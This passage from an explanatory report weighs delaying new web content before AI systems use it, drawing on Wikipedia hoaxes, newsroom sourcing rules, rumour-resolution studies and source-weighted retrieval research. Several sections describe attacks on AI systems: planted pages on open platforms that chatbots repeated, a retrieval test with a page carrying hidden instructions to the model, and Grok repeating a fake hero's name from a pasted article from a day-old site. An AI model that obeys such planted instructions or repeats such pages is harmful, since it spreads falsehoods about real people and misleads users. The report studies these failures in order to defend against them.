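To test how convincing the successful hoaxes were, the researchers showed people 320 pairs of articles, each with one hoax and one real article of similar length and formatting. Ten people judged each pair without looking anything up. They picked the hoax 66% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links, although the hoax was more often the longer one.

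A classifier, a program trained on examples of both kinds, got 86% of the same pairs right. It used information that the people did not have, including the author's editing history and how often other articles had mentioned the subject. Using only the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than chance. So the comparison does not show that programs are better than people at spotting a hoax from the article alone. Trained patrollers, who can search the web and look up the author, would presumably also have done better than 66%.

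Almost everything the classifier used was available the moment the article went online. A system could run such a check immediately and hold back only the suspicious articles instead of making them all wait. People would still need to review the results. On single articles the classifier was right 92% of the time, but half of the articles in that test were hoaxes. If only 10 of every 1,000 new articles were hoaxes, and the classifier were equally accurate on hoaxes and honest articles, it would flag about 9 hoaxes and 79 honest articles.

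An AI company could copy this method for Wikipedia, where every author's history is public, but it would have much less information about authors on most other websites.

### AI-written articles and the reviewers' workload

Length, links and references helped hoaxes survive. These used to take some effort to produce, but a language model can now write a long article with links and references in seconds. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran two AI detectors on recently created pages and found markedly more AI-written text than in pages from before GPT-3.5.

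In 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed administrators to delete an AI-generated article without the usual discussion if it meets certain criteria, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes. That November, they adopted a guideline against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). By October 2026, IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) was calling the position a ban.

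Reviewers cannot rely on AI detectors alone, however. According to 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, even a very high detector score is not valid grounds for speedy deletion, because people sometimes write in the same style as AI and the tools make mistakes. The more time-consuming problem is references that exist but do not support the text. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, the German and French sources were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different creature. Reviewers can find such errors only by reading the sources, which takes far longer than checking the formatting.

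It is harder to show that AI has made the queues longer. Samwalton9-WMF found that monthly submissions to Articles for Creation in 2025 were about 23% above the earlier average, and reviews about 25% above. Part of the increase came from resubmissions, since the number of different drafts rose by only about 13%. He had expected the additional submissions to be worse, perhaps because AI had written them, but reviewers accepted about the same share as before. However, his count leaves out drafts that administrators deleted before formal review, which probably include the most obvious AI-written ones.

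## How do newsrooms decide that fresh information is ready to publish?

Newsrooms put new information through a form of probation that ends when they have enough evidence to publish it. How much they need depends on where the information comes from and how much harm a mistake could do. Reuters, the Associated Press (AP) and the BBC set no fixed waiting time in their written standards, so an editor might run a police statement within minutes and hold an anonymous accusation for weeks.

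### When one source is enough

A source can be a person, a document, a recording or another organisation's report. According to Reuters' *Standards & Values*, the best source on an event is generally a Reuters journalist or camera that witnessed it. A named source is usually better than an unnamed one, and two sources are better than one. Reporters should weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, and should try to disprove a story as well as prove it.

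Reuters publishes news from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases. The source must be trusted and know the facts directly, and the story needs special authorisation. In 2008, the Associated Press had a similar rule that told reporters to hold a story while they tried to reach more sources. It accepted one source only in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gave information so detailed that nobody could question it. The Associated Press (2024) still asks for more than one source when the sources are anonymous.

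Some older BBC guidance is public because the BBC gave it to the Leveson Inquiry, which investigated the conduct of the British press. According to the BBC's *Breaking News*, the news website generally aimed for two independent sources, with several exceptions. A report from the Press Association, the British news agency, could be enough for a UK story, but staff still treated details such as a death toll with caution until BBC material or a phone call confirmed them. The BBC has since rewritten its editorial guidelines, most recently in 2025 (Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*), so these may not be its current rules.

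The death toll exception would be useful in an AI system. The BBC could report an explosion straight away and hold back the number of dead because it judged each claim separately. A system that holds back whole pages has to release both claims or neither.

The BBC's guidance also allowed staff to rely on AP for material such as a Pentagon statement. That was reasonable, but in 2013 hackers took over AP's Twitter account and falsely reported that someone had bombed the White House and injured President Obama, and US stocks fell. Reuters warns its reporters that a source may be an impostor and that someone may tamper with any message. An AI system that trusts an organisation therefore needs to check that the organisation really published the text.

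Reuters ordinarily puts accuracy above speed: "It's better to be late than wrong." The BBC's 2005 guidelines did the same, as the law firm CMS noted at the time in *New BBC Editorial Guidelines*. But urgency can lower the standard of evidence. Reuters aims to report facts, not rumours, yet when a rumour moves a market, its reporters are expected to explain why prices are changing and try to confirm or refute the rumour. If the market is moving violently enough, they may publish before they have confirmed or refuted it.

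But a delay is only useful if someone is checking the story. Another BBC document tells staff that when a major story breaks, they can no longer "sit around waiting for a second source" and have to find one. A reporter spends the delay calling the police, the hospital and the bureau nearest the event.

### Photos, videos and unconfirmed claims

Before publishing a stranger's photo or video, a newsroom has to establish that it is genuine and shows the event it is supposed to show. PBS, the US public broadcaster, tells producers not to assume either. One of its suggestions is to check the metadata, the information in a file about when and how it was made. Social media sites often remove this, so reporters also search for older copies of the image, compare the buildings in it with maps and street photographs, and try to reach the person who took it.

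The Associated Press (AP) does not let reporters quote a social media post if they don't know who wrote it, according to its *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*. Reporters can use a press release, but AP's *Telling the Story* requires them to judge its credibility and add information from other sources. Many AI search systems would treat the same press release as an ordinary web page.

When a newsroom can't confirm something important, it can still report who is making the claim. BBC's *News Online Guidance* allowed a report from a single agency only with great care and clear attribution. AP credits other outlets for facts it has not confirmed. If those facts turn out to be wrong, AP also names the outlet in its correction, according to *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources*. Reuters tells its reporters to be explicit about what they don't know.

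An AI answer could also say who made a claim and whether it has been confirmed. "One local website names the man, and the police have not confirmed it" tells a reader much more than a label marking the page as three hours old. But if a false claim accuses a private person of a crime, repeating it with careful attribution may do nearly as much damage as stating it outright.

Corrections are harder for a chatbot than for a newspaper. Reuters promises to correct errors promptly, clearly and comprehensively, and a newspaper can add the correction to the article that contained the mistake. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person, so someone who got a wrong answer won't see the corrected one unless they ask again or the company contacts them. This is a reason for an AI company to require more evidence than a newspaper would for claims that could seriously hurt someone.

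### How long checking takes

Some checks take minutes, such as reading a passage back to a source. Most news organisations approve of this when the reporter is unsure of a fact, according to the Online News Association. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, false reports spread that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded, and corrections appeared in less than an hour.

Three studies give a better idea of the usual range: *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015), *Hoaxy* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2016), and *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (Wack, Duskin and Hodel, 2024). The researchers timed different things, which probably explains much of the variation in their results.

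| What the researchers timed | Typical time |
|---|---|
| From a true rumour's first post to the post that confirmed it (Zubiaga and colleagues) | About 2 hours |
| From a false rumour's first post to the post that refuted it (Zubiaga and colleagues) | More than 14 hours |
| From the sharing of fake news to the sharing of fact-checks (Shao and colleagues) | About 13 hours |
| From an election rumour's first post to the first fact-check (Wack and colleagues) | 4 days |

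Zubiaga and colleagues followed nine news events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. Journalists on the team went through widely shared tweets, picked out those that introduced unverified claims, and later marked any tweets that settled them. In the team's sample of 330 conversations about these rumours, 159 were about rumours that proved true, 68 were about rumours that proved false, and 103, almost a third, were about rumours that nobody had settled.

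The median times are probably too short. The journalists found no tweet that settled 98 of the 227 true and false rumours, and some of these may have been settled after they stopped collecting. The 330 conversations also covered only 140 separate stories, so one story could count several times. Finally, the times are for when the answer appeared on Twitter, and a newsroom may have had it earlier.

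False rumours take much longer to settle than true ones, probably because they are harder to check. One official statement or good photograph can confirm that something happened, but refuting a rumour usually means establishing what happened instead or waiting for the person concerned to turn up. When Vladimir Putin disappeared from public view for ten days in March 2015, people speculated that he was ill or dead. He denied it on the eleventh day, so holding the story for a few hours or a day would not have been long enough.

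Shao and colleagues counted tweets that linked to 71 fake news sites and six fact-checking sites over about three months. They shifted one series of counts against the other by up to 48 hours in either direction, and the rises and falls matched best at a shift of 13 hours. This figure describes Twitter traffic as a whole and doesn't show that any particular fact-check came 13 hours after the story it corrected. The researchers also couldn't have detected a lag of four days, because they didn't try shifts that long.

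Wack and colleagues searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories about the 2022 US midterm elections and found them for only 63. Fact-checkers had covered all nine stories about supposedly impossible vote counts, but only six of the 32 about people being prevented from voting, which are harder to check from a desk. Widely shared stories were not much more likely to be fact-checked than others.

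The four-day median overstates how long readers waited for any correction, because the researchers counted only pages that used the term "fact-check" and came from outlets that a ratings site judged unbiased and highly credible. An ordinary news story that corrected a rumour on the first evening did not count. But an AI system that relies on labelled fact-checks would face the same delay.

### A hold of two hours or of one day

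A two-hour hold would do little against false rumours like these, because most would not yet have been refuted. About half of the true ones would have been confirmed by then, but if the system released everything at that point, nearly all the false ones might get through too. A one-day hold would probably catch most of the false rumours that were eventually refuted, but it would also delay the typical true report for 22 hours after its confirmation.

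Releasing each claim only when someone confirms it avoids this choice. The typical true report would wait about two hours, and a false one would be held back unless someone wrongly confirmed it.

A long wait without confirmation also seems to be evidence against a claim. Of the 227 rumours that proved true or false, 68 (30%) were false. Zubiaga and colleagues report that the vast majority of the true ones took less than five hours to resolve. If that means 80%, about 32 true rumours were still unresolved after five hours. At least 34 false ones were too, because the median false rumour took over 14 hours to resolve. A rumour still unresolved after five hours was therefore at least as likely to be false as true. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that the rumours with a known resolution time are typical of the rest.

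When dozens of reporters are trying to confirm the same claim in a big news story, five hours of silence is closer to a reason to doubt the claim than a reason to trust it. A timer that counts only the hours would release the claim anyway. Silence is not a reason for doubt when the subject is so obscure that nobody is trying to confirm it, as with the made-up deodorant brand.

A missing fact-check is not a sign that a claim is true, either. In the election study, 32% of the first fact-checks took more than a week, so only about 43 of the 135 rumours had been fact-checked after seven days. A system that held each claim for a week and then released those without a fact-check would have released about 92 of the rumours.

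An AI system also cannot rely on how many people repeat a claim. Zubiaga and colleagues found that Twitter users tended to support unverified rumours whether or not the rumours later proved true. News organisations' tweets looked well supported and certain, but often contained unverified information that turned out to be false. The same paper describes an earlier study of three false rumours after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which tweets supporting them outnumbered tweets denying them by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1.

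### The invented quotation in Maurice Jarre's obituaries

The French film composer Maurice Jarre died on March 28, 2009. Shane Fitzgerald, a 22-year-old student at University College Dublin, saw the news, invented a quotation in which Jarre called his life "one long soundtrack", and added it to the composer's Wikipedia article. This took him less than 15 minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, and he wanted to show how much journalists rely on the internet.

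Wikipedia's editors removed the quotation within minutes because it had no source. Fitzgerald put it back, and one of his attempts stayed up for more than 24 hours (The Irish Times' *Student's Wikipedia hoax quote used worldwide in newspaper obituaries*). Obituaries began running three days after Jarre's death, according to The Signpost's *In the news* (2009). The quotation appeared in the Guardian, the Independent, the website of BBC Music Magazine, and newspapers in India and Australia.

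Nobody noticed for weeks, until Fitzgerald wrote to the newspapers himself. He had expected them to leave the quotation out because it had no source. Some may have done so, but those obituaries can't be counted, so the case can't show how often journalists failed to check. The Guardian printed a correction. The Irish Times found the quotation still on dozens of blogs, websites and newspaper pages after Wikipedia and several of the publications had removed it.

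A one-day hold on Wikipedia edits would not reliably have stopped this, since one version lasted longer than a day. Waiting longer could even have made the quotation look more credible, because on the first night it was on one Wikipedia page, but a week later a search would have found it in several respected newspapers.

According to International Business Times' *Irish student's Jarre wiki hoax dupes journalists*, the Guardian said the fake Jarre quotation seemed to have started on Wikipedia before other websites copied it. A journalist who found it on one of those websites and then on Wikipedia might have thought that two sources confirmed it, when there was only one. The Guardian's readers' editor, who handles complaints about the paper, concluded that journalists should use information from Wikipedia only if they can trace it to a reliable primary source.

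A simple calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose each source is wrong about a certain kind of claim 10% of the time. If three sources make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If two of them copied the first, it is still one in ten. When nobody knows whether they copied, the chance is

P(all wrong) = c × e + (1 − c) × eᵏ

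where c is the chance that all the pages come from one original, e is the error rate of a single source, and k is the number of pages. With c = 0.5 and e = 0.1, three matching pages leave a 5.05% chance of error, and a hundred pages leave 5%. The other 97 pages add almost nothing. Finding out whether the first three copied each other would be far more useful.

News organisations still repeat false stories from other sources. The Baron's *Top editor denies Reuters has abandoned accuracy for speed* (2009) reports that Reuters had republished other organisations' stories that proved inaccurate. In October 2025, the Independent and the Express ran a false story about the actor Patricia Routledge, citing the same blog as their main source. The blog's author did not claim to have interviewed her. *I have no facts and I must scream* (2025) reports that checking the story against her stage career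 took ten minutes. The Independent removed its article after an email about it, but the Express did not.

Planted pages exploit the same weakness on purpose. The Jarre case needed no such effort, because newspapers and websites made the copies for free.

### Grok and the Bondi Beach attack

On December 14, 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Answers from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, misidentified him as "Edward Crabtree", a fictitious 43-year-old IT professional.

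The false name came from a website called The Daily, which someone had registered in Iceland that same day. According to Information Age's *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, a user asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it correctly answered Ahmed. A second user then gave Grok the text of The Daily's article, and Grok repeated the false story, including an invented visit from the prime minister.

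Grok stated the new name as fact without looking for corroboration. Under the AP rule, a single source is enough only if it is an authoritative figure with detailed knowledge, and The Daily was an unknown website a few hours old. Reuters forbids its journalists to use anything from the internet unless they can verify where it came from. A few minutes on The Daily's site would have been enough to reject it, because its only other readable article appeared to be a sham report about a climate summit and its remaining links led nowhere.

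Waiting was unnecessary in this case because Grok had already given the right answer. Local news outlets had identified Ahmed, and the state premier, Chris Minns, posted a photograph of his visit to Ahmed in hospital. A newsroom with two conflicting names would have compared the evidence for each, but Grok seems to have accepted whichever name the user had supplied most recently.

A hold on new domains would have kept The Daily out of Grok's search results, but it would not have covered text that a user pasted into the conversation. A probation rule needs to cover pasted text too. The system could treat it as material supplied by the user and say that it cannot confirm the contents.

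Grok corrected itself fairly quickly. According to Startup Daily, it repeated the false name for about an hour, then alternated between the false and real names, and then called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news". Information Age found that Grok still occasionally repeated the false name after that, including in reply to a question about a children's book. AAP FactCheck, part of Australia's national news agency, published its correction the day after the attack (Atkinson, 2025, *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*). By then the claim was also spreading independently of Grok. X users reposted one of the false posts more than 2,000 times, according to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*.

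Grok also misidentified the main piece of evidence, describing the real video of Ahmed and the gunman as an old clip of a man trimming a palm tree, according to AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*. Large news organisations and the Sydney authorities had verified the video (EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*). A system that can't assess eyewitness images should tell users that, or rely on those who have checked them.

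One chatbot's mistakes on one day are weak evidence about the others. Hammond Pearce, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that Grok has more trouble with accuracy than its competitors and much more limited moderation. But the problem is not confined to Grok. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given it misinformation about false online claims, both before and after it published articles on them. Holding a claim until a correction is published does not help if the chatbot fails to find the correction or ignores it.

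### Could software apply the rule of independent sources?

Software could help trace a claim to its source. It could group pages that share unusual wording, sort each group by date, and follow links and phrases such as "according to" back to the earliest version. For the Jarre quotation, this would have led to an unreferenced Wikipedia edit, leaving the system with one weak source to assess instead of a dozen newspapers.

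Matching words don't prove there is a problem, because a real quotation also appears in the same words everywhere. The earliest version should give some reason to believe the quotation, such as a recording or a named interviewer. Software would often find that the earliest version is no longer online or never was.

Reworded copies are harder to detect. A language model can turn one press release into 20 articles with no sentence in common. Two reporters can also write completely different stories after speaking to the same police officer, and if the officer was mistaken, both stories are wrong.

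Even people find it hard to judge what kind of evidence a short post offers. In 2015, Zubiaga and colleagues paid online workers to label whether each tweet relied on first-hand experience, a link, a picture, a quoted person or something else. Individual labels matched the majority's choice 75% of the time for tweets that started a conversation and 58% for replies. Current models may do better than those workers, but these figures give an idea of how often the answer is unclear from the text alone.

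A reporter can resolve the uncertainty by asking the source. AP's 2008 rules told reporters to find out how an anonymous source knew the information was accurate before agreeing to use it. A search system normally works only with what the page already contains, and someone writing a false page can invent a witness as easily as a name. The Daily's article even carried the byline "Rebecca Chen" and described her as a senior crime reporter.

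Counting sources would also be the wrong rule for facts that have only one authoritative source, such as passport fees. The older BBC guidance handled this by listing cases where one source was enough. An AI system would need a similar list and would have to decide for each claim whether the publisher is in a position to know.

No one seems to have published a test of whether an AI system can tell independent sources from copies. Full Fact and NPR graded the chatbots' final answers, which can be right even when the system has counted one source five times. A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could collect a few hundred stories whose origins they know, including news agency reports, old hoaxes and events that several reporters witnessed separately. They could add copies reworded by a language model, then ask each system to group the pages by original source. They would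 need to count how often a system mistakes copies for independent sources, which lets hoaxes through, and how often it mistakes independent reports for copies, which holds back true news.

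## Can trusted sources be let through sooner?

An AI system could shorten or skip the wait for sources with a good record, which would spare most honest publishers the delay. A trust tier is a class of sources, authors or accounts whose new content faces lighter or heavier checks than others'.

Suppose 1,000 new pages arrive in a day. Established sources publish 900 of them, one of which is false, and unknown sources publish 100, ten of which are false. Holding every page delays 989 accurate pages to catch at most 11 false ones. Holding only the pages from unknown sources delays 90 accurate pages and can still catch ten false ones.

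This saving lasts only while false pages stay in the lower tier. Once established sources skip the wait, manipulators have a reason to publish through them.

### English Wikipedia's account levels

English Wikipedia gives accounts more freedom as they age and make more edits. Its user access levels page lists two automatic thresholds, and editors have to apply for anything higher.

| Level | How an account gets it | What it unlocks |
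|---|---|---|
| Autoconfirmed | Automatically, after more than 4 days and 10 edits | Publishing articles directly, editing semi-protected pages, skipping the Pending Changes queue |
| Extended confirmed | Automatically, at 30 days and 500 edits | Editing pages with extended protection, often on bitterly disputed topics |
| Pending changes reviewer | On request, if the editor shows a need | Approving other people's held edits |
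| Autopatrolled | On request | New articles count as reviewed at once, so the 90-day exclusion from search engines never applies |

The automatic levels take little effort to reach. Ten edits take a few minutes, so the lower threshold mainly stops people who act on impulse. At a minute each, 500 edits take more than eight hours. Someone who wants 20 such accounts has to make 500 edits on each, but the 30-day waits can all run at the same time.

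English Wikipedia's guideline on gaming the system covers pointless edits made to reach a higher access level, and administrators can remove that level. It is unclear how often people do this, because an account that reaches the level by making small, plausible corrections looks like a keen beginner's. Wikipedia has also set stricter requirements for accounts that are harder to trace. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Turn autoconfirmed into a usergroup with autopromotion* gives a threshold of 90 days and 100 edits for people who connect through Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

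An edit count measures an editor's experience but not their accuracy. Someone can correct 500 spelling mistakes and then add a false date. Wikipedia can tolerate this because other editors still see the edit and can undo it. An AI company that copied Wikipedia's thresholds without its patrollers would leave out the stronger safeguard.

### The list of rated sources

Wikipedia's editors also rate the publications they cite. Their Perennial Sources list summarises past arguments about sources that keep coming up, with ratings that range from "generally reliable" to "should not be used".

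The list is too short to sort the web. Even the English version, the most developed, ranks only a few hundred websites, in a form that software can't easily read, according to Wikimedia's *WikiSignals.org*. A system that treated every other site as unknown would hold back nearly everything. WikiSignals, a volunteer project, covers more than 70,000 sites and adds registration dates and traffic ranks to the reliability assessments. However, a registration date doesn't indicate accuracy, and traffic mostly measures fame.

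As far as the public record shows, an AI company can't yet buy the list as a data feed. A proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator would turn the list's "banned" and "considered reliable" tags into a signal refreshed each month, but a related task there, *Reference Quality {Content Integrity}*, was still open in May 2026. Researchers are trying to extend such ratings with software. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that assesses the web domains cited in articles without depending on the article's language.

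### Signals from authors and edits

Wikimedia Enterprise, the paid service described earlier, already sells some of the data a tier system needs. This data includes editors' advanced rights, which Wikimedia Enterprise (2023) describes as a sign that others trust the editor. The service has also added "reference need" and "reference risk" scores, which concern missing and doubtful citations.

Revert risk, the estimated chance that editors will undo an edit, is the signal closest to a probation rule. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* gives the example of an edit with a 74% revert risk and suggests that customers either use the latest edit or wait for the next one, depending on how much risk they accept. A customer who accepts up to 80% risk would use this edit immediately, while one who accepts only up to 50% would wait.

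Revert risk predicts whether editors will revert an edit, not whether the edit is true. A careful falsehood that editors tend to miss would probably get a low risk score. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes such signals as context for the customer's own decision, not as filters or judgements of truth.

Few other websites offer anything comparable. An AI company could look up a domain's registration date and how its subject matter has changed over the years. Knowing whether a site reviews posts before publishing them seems most useful, but the company shouldn't take the site's word for it. Posting harmless test articles, as Liu and colleagues did, is a better way to find out.

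### What happens when retrieval favours reliable sources

Researchers have tested several ways to give reliable sources more weight in retrieval, with mixed results. The simplest comes from Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They multiplied each page's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × weight

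The weights ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.40 for user-generated content, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A government page with a similarity of 0.5 (score 0.45) therefore ranks above a forum post with a similarity of 0.9 (score 0.36).

They tried this on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to mislead. Across ten questions with five results each, the number of relevant results rose from 24 of 50 to 36 of 50, but the number of planted results fell only from 16 to 14. The planted count fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. It apparently rose because the weights also pushed down harmless pages that had been keeping planted ones out of the top five.

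This is a tiny test, but the weak effect on planted pages is still discouraging because the set-up favoured the method. Every planted page was correctly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated. When the researchers gave planted pages more respectable labels, the method was less effective at suppressing them.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, used a page's search rank as the measure of reliability, on the theory that manipulators find it harder to reach the top. Their method for long result lists draws two pages at random, favouring high-ranked ones, and has the model answer from those two. It does this 20 times, finds the largest group of answers that don't contradict each other, and writes the final answer from the pages behind that group. With 50 pages, the weight of the page at rank i is proportional to

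0.9^(i − 1)

so each draw has about a 10% chance of picking the top page and a 0.06% chance of picking the last one. Over 40 draws, the last page has only about a 2% chance of appearing at all.

In the test of the method, one of the 50 pages contained hidden instructions to the model. The table shows the percentage of questions about recent news that were answered correctly.

| Page attacked | Mistral-7B, no defence | Mistral-7B, weighted | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, weighted |
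|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 72 | 71 | 77 |
| 50th | 9 | 72 | 55 | 77 |
| 25th | 20 | 68 | 66 | 79 |
| 1st | 41 | 54 | 44 | 69 |

The weighting made an attack on the bottom page harmless and didn't reduce accuracy when there was no attack. But an attack on the top page still lowered Mistral-7B's score by 18 points. When the same model wrote short biographies and the top page was the attacked one, it scored 57.5 out of 100 with the defence and 67.9 without it. Giving trusted pages more influence makes the answer depend more on those pages being sound.

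Neither method works out which sources deserve trust. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate this by cross-checking. The system asks many factual questions, answers each one separately from every source, and takes a vote. It then scores each source:

reliability = answers that match the winning answer ÷ questions the source answers

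The next round of voting gives more weight to sources with higher scores, and the process repeats until the scores settle. In one example, two sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018 and one dated it to November 2017. An unweighted vote picks 2018, but the weighted vote picks 2017, the correct year, because the third source had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and the other two had 0.26 and 0.32, a total of 0.58.

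On real sources, the method correctly judged 95% of one politician's statements and 93% of another's. For an account on X that posts breaking news, it was right only 79.5% of the time, because little else had been published to check the posts against. It also rated that account 0.66, which is somewhat too low given that 74% of its posts were true. Cross-checking therefore works least well on new content, which is the content a probation period covers.

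The weights must also still have an effect when a language model reads the passages. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The models generally preferred the version from a government agency, then a newspaper, then a private person or social media user. But when the social media version appeared twice, every model switched to it, even if both copies came from the same user.

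Listing two users above a single copy of the text had much less effect than repeating the text, so a system could protect its tiers by merging duplicates before the model reads them. Extra training also helped, cutting the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

None of these experiments included a delay. They show what happens when a system demotes a doubtful source, but nobody seems to have tested whether demoting a source only for its first days or weeks would work as well.

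### Trusted domains where anyone can post

Letting a domain's content through sooner does the same for anything posted there, whoever wrote it. As described earlier, ordinary users can post on most of the domains that AI platforms cite most often. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the marketing software company Ahrefs published a fake investigation of an invented brand on Medium, an open blogging platform. Gemini, Grok, Google's AI Mode, Perplexity and Copilot all repeated its claims over those in the brand's official FAQ, including the wrong founder and city.

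The same thing can happen on Google's own domain. Techlicious describes an example from the security company Netcraft, in which Perplexity's top result for the Wells Fargo login page was a phishing page on Google Sites, where anyone can build a website at a google.com address. The writer doubts that such errors are common, and one example can't show how often they happen, but it does show why a tier for all of google.com would be far too broad.

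Wikipedia's list rates parts of a site separately. It has rated articles by Forbes staff as generally reliable and those by Forbes.com's outside contributors as generally unreliable, although both appear on the same domain.

Google announced a similar policy for search in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May. The policy, on site reputation abuse, forbids sites from publishing third-party pages to exploit the host's standing in search results. A typical case is a newspaper that rents out a section to a coupon company. In November 2024 Google clarified that such pages break the rule even if the host supervises them. Google has also said that its ranking systems can treat a section that differs sharply from the rest of a site as a separate site, so the section no longer benefits from the site's reputation.

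An AI company could apply the same idea to probation by giving each section of a site its own record. But Google's policy exempts forums, comment sections and other places meant for users' posts, so it would not have covered the Medium article or most of the posts in the Fudan experiments. It targets publishers who rent out their reputation, and some have resisted it. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under the policy.

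### Bought and borrowed reputations

A good record belongs to an account or a web address, and someone else can take over either one. The firm behind the $14 order posted from older accounts, and lapsed domains are a known problem in image datasets. Hwang and colleagues also warn that a hacked account could suddenly spread false information while it still has a good score.

A shopping study published in November 2026 suggests that chatbots are poor at judging whether a web address can still be trusted. Podqi, which sells protection against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky site. The rates were 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

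Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that some of the risky sites posed as retailers that no longer exist. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment and only 9% warned against it. Across all answers, roughly one in 20 recommended a risky site. Antipov writes that in one case Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

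Podqi has an interest in alarming results, and it defined risk broadly, counting links that came with a warning, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains that a scammer might buy later. The rate also fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, and the study didn't measure whether anyone lost money. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* gives a much lower figure, with malicious links in 1.7% of AI answers. Netcraft sells protection too, but it asked only for the login pages of large banks and retail brands, which are probably easier to find than a small brand's regional shop.

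The abandoned domains matter most for trust tiers. A chatbot may recommend a dead address because it once belonged to a real shop. If a scammer buys that address, they also get the shop's record, and a hold on new domains would not stop the site. Podqi's study did not document such a purchase.

In a better-documented case, reported by Futurism, ChatGPT recommended scammers' fake shops to people asking for bags from Russell & Bromley, a British chain that went into administration in January 2026 and no longer had an official website. OpenAI removed the sites from its search index, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. If the scammers had set up these sites on newly registered domains, a hold on new domains might well have kept them out.

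A tier system could therefore restart the probation period whenever a site changes owner. When someone re-registers a fully lapsed domain, it gets a new registration date, which is easy to detect. A domain sold while still active keeps its old date, so the system would have to look for other signs, such as articles about loans suddenly appearing on a shoe shop's site. Restarting the period would also penalise honest buyers, but only for the length of the hold.

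### How tiers favour incumbents

New publishers start without a record, and building one takes time even if they never make a mistake. If someone checks n claims from a source and all of them are correct, the highest error rate that still fits the evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all ten of a source's checked claims are correct, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, and it takes 100 correct claims to lower that limit to about 3%. A local news site that publishes one checkable claim a week would need almost two years to reach 100, while a large newspaper might reach it in a day.

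Language models may themselves be biased towards popular sources. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models favoured newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers, even though all the sources were fictional. A tier system that also used traffic as a sign of trust would count popularity a second time.

Some scoring rules make it riskier to let trusted sources through sooner. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) proposes a running score for each source that changes with user feedback. A source that has collected points for years could publish a lot of false material before its score fell below a newcomer's, unless the system gave recent mistakes more weight.

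But current AI answers don't always favour established names. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment in which the marketing agency Fractl invented a company with no website or customers, and AI models often recommended the fake company alongside real competitors. Strict tiers would stop this, but they would also hold back content from a real company in its first week. In the Ahrefs test, one chatbot never repeated the false details, but it also never used the invented brand's official website.

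Wikipedia's automatic thresholds are fairer in one respect, because they are public and anyone can meet them within about a month. An AI company could publish similar conditions for leaving the lowest tier, though manipulators would read them too. How much slower entry would hurt small publishers is a separate question, but the tiers should at least not depend on fame.

### Rating the domain, the author or the claim

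An AI company could attach a record to a whole domain, to an author or to a single claim. Each needs different information.

| What the system rates | What it would need | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A checked sample of past claims, notice of changes of owner, and a map of sections open to outsiders | Open platforms, lapsed domains, new sites |
| Author | Stable account names, account ages and posting histories, which the platform would have to share | Bought or hacked accounts, pages with invented bylines |
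| Claim | The original source, independent evidence, and someone or something able to assess it | Obscure subjects, breaking news, high cost |

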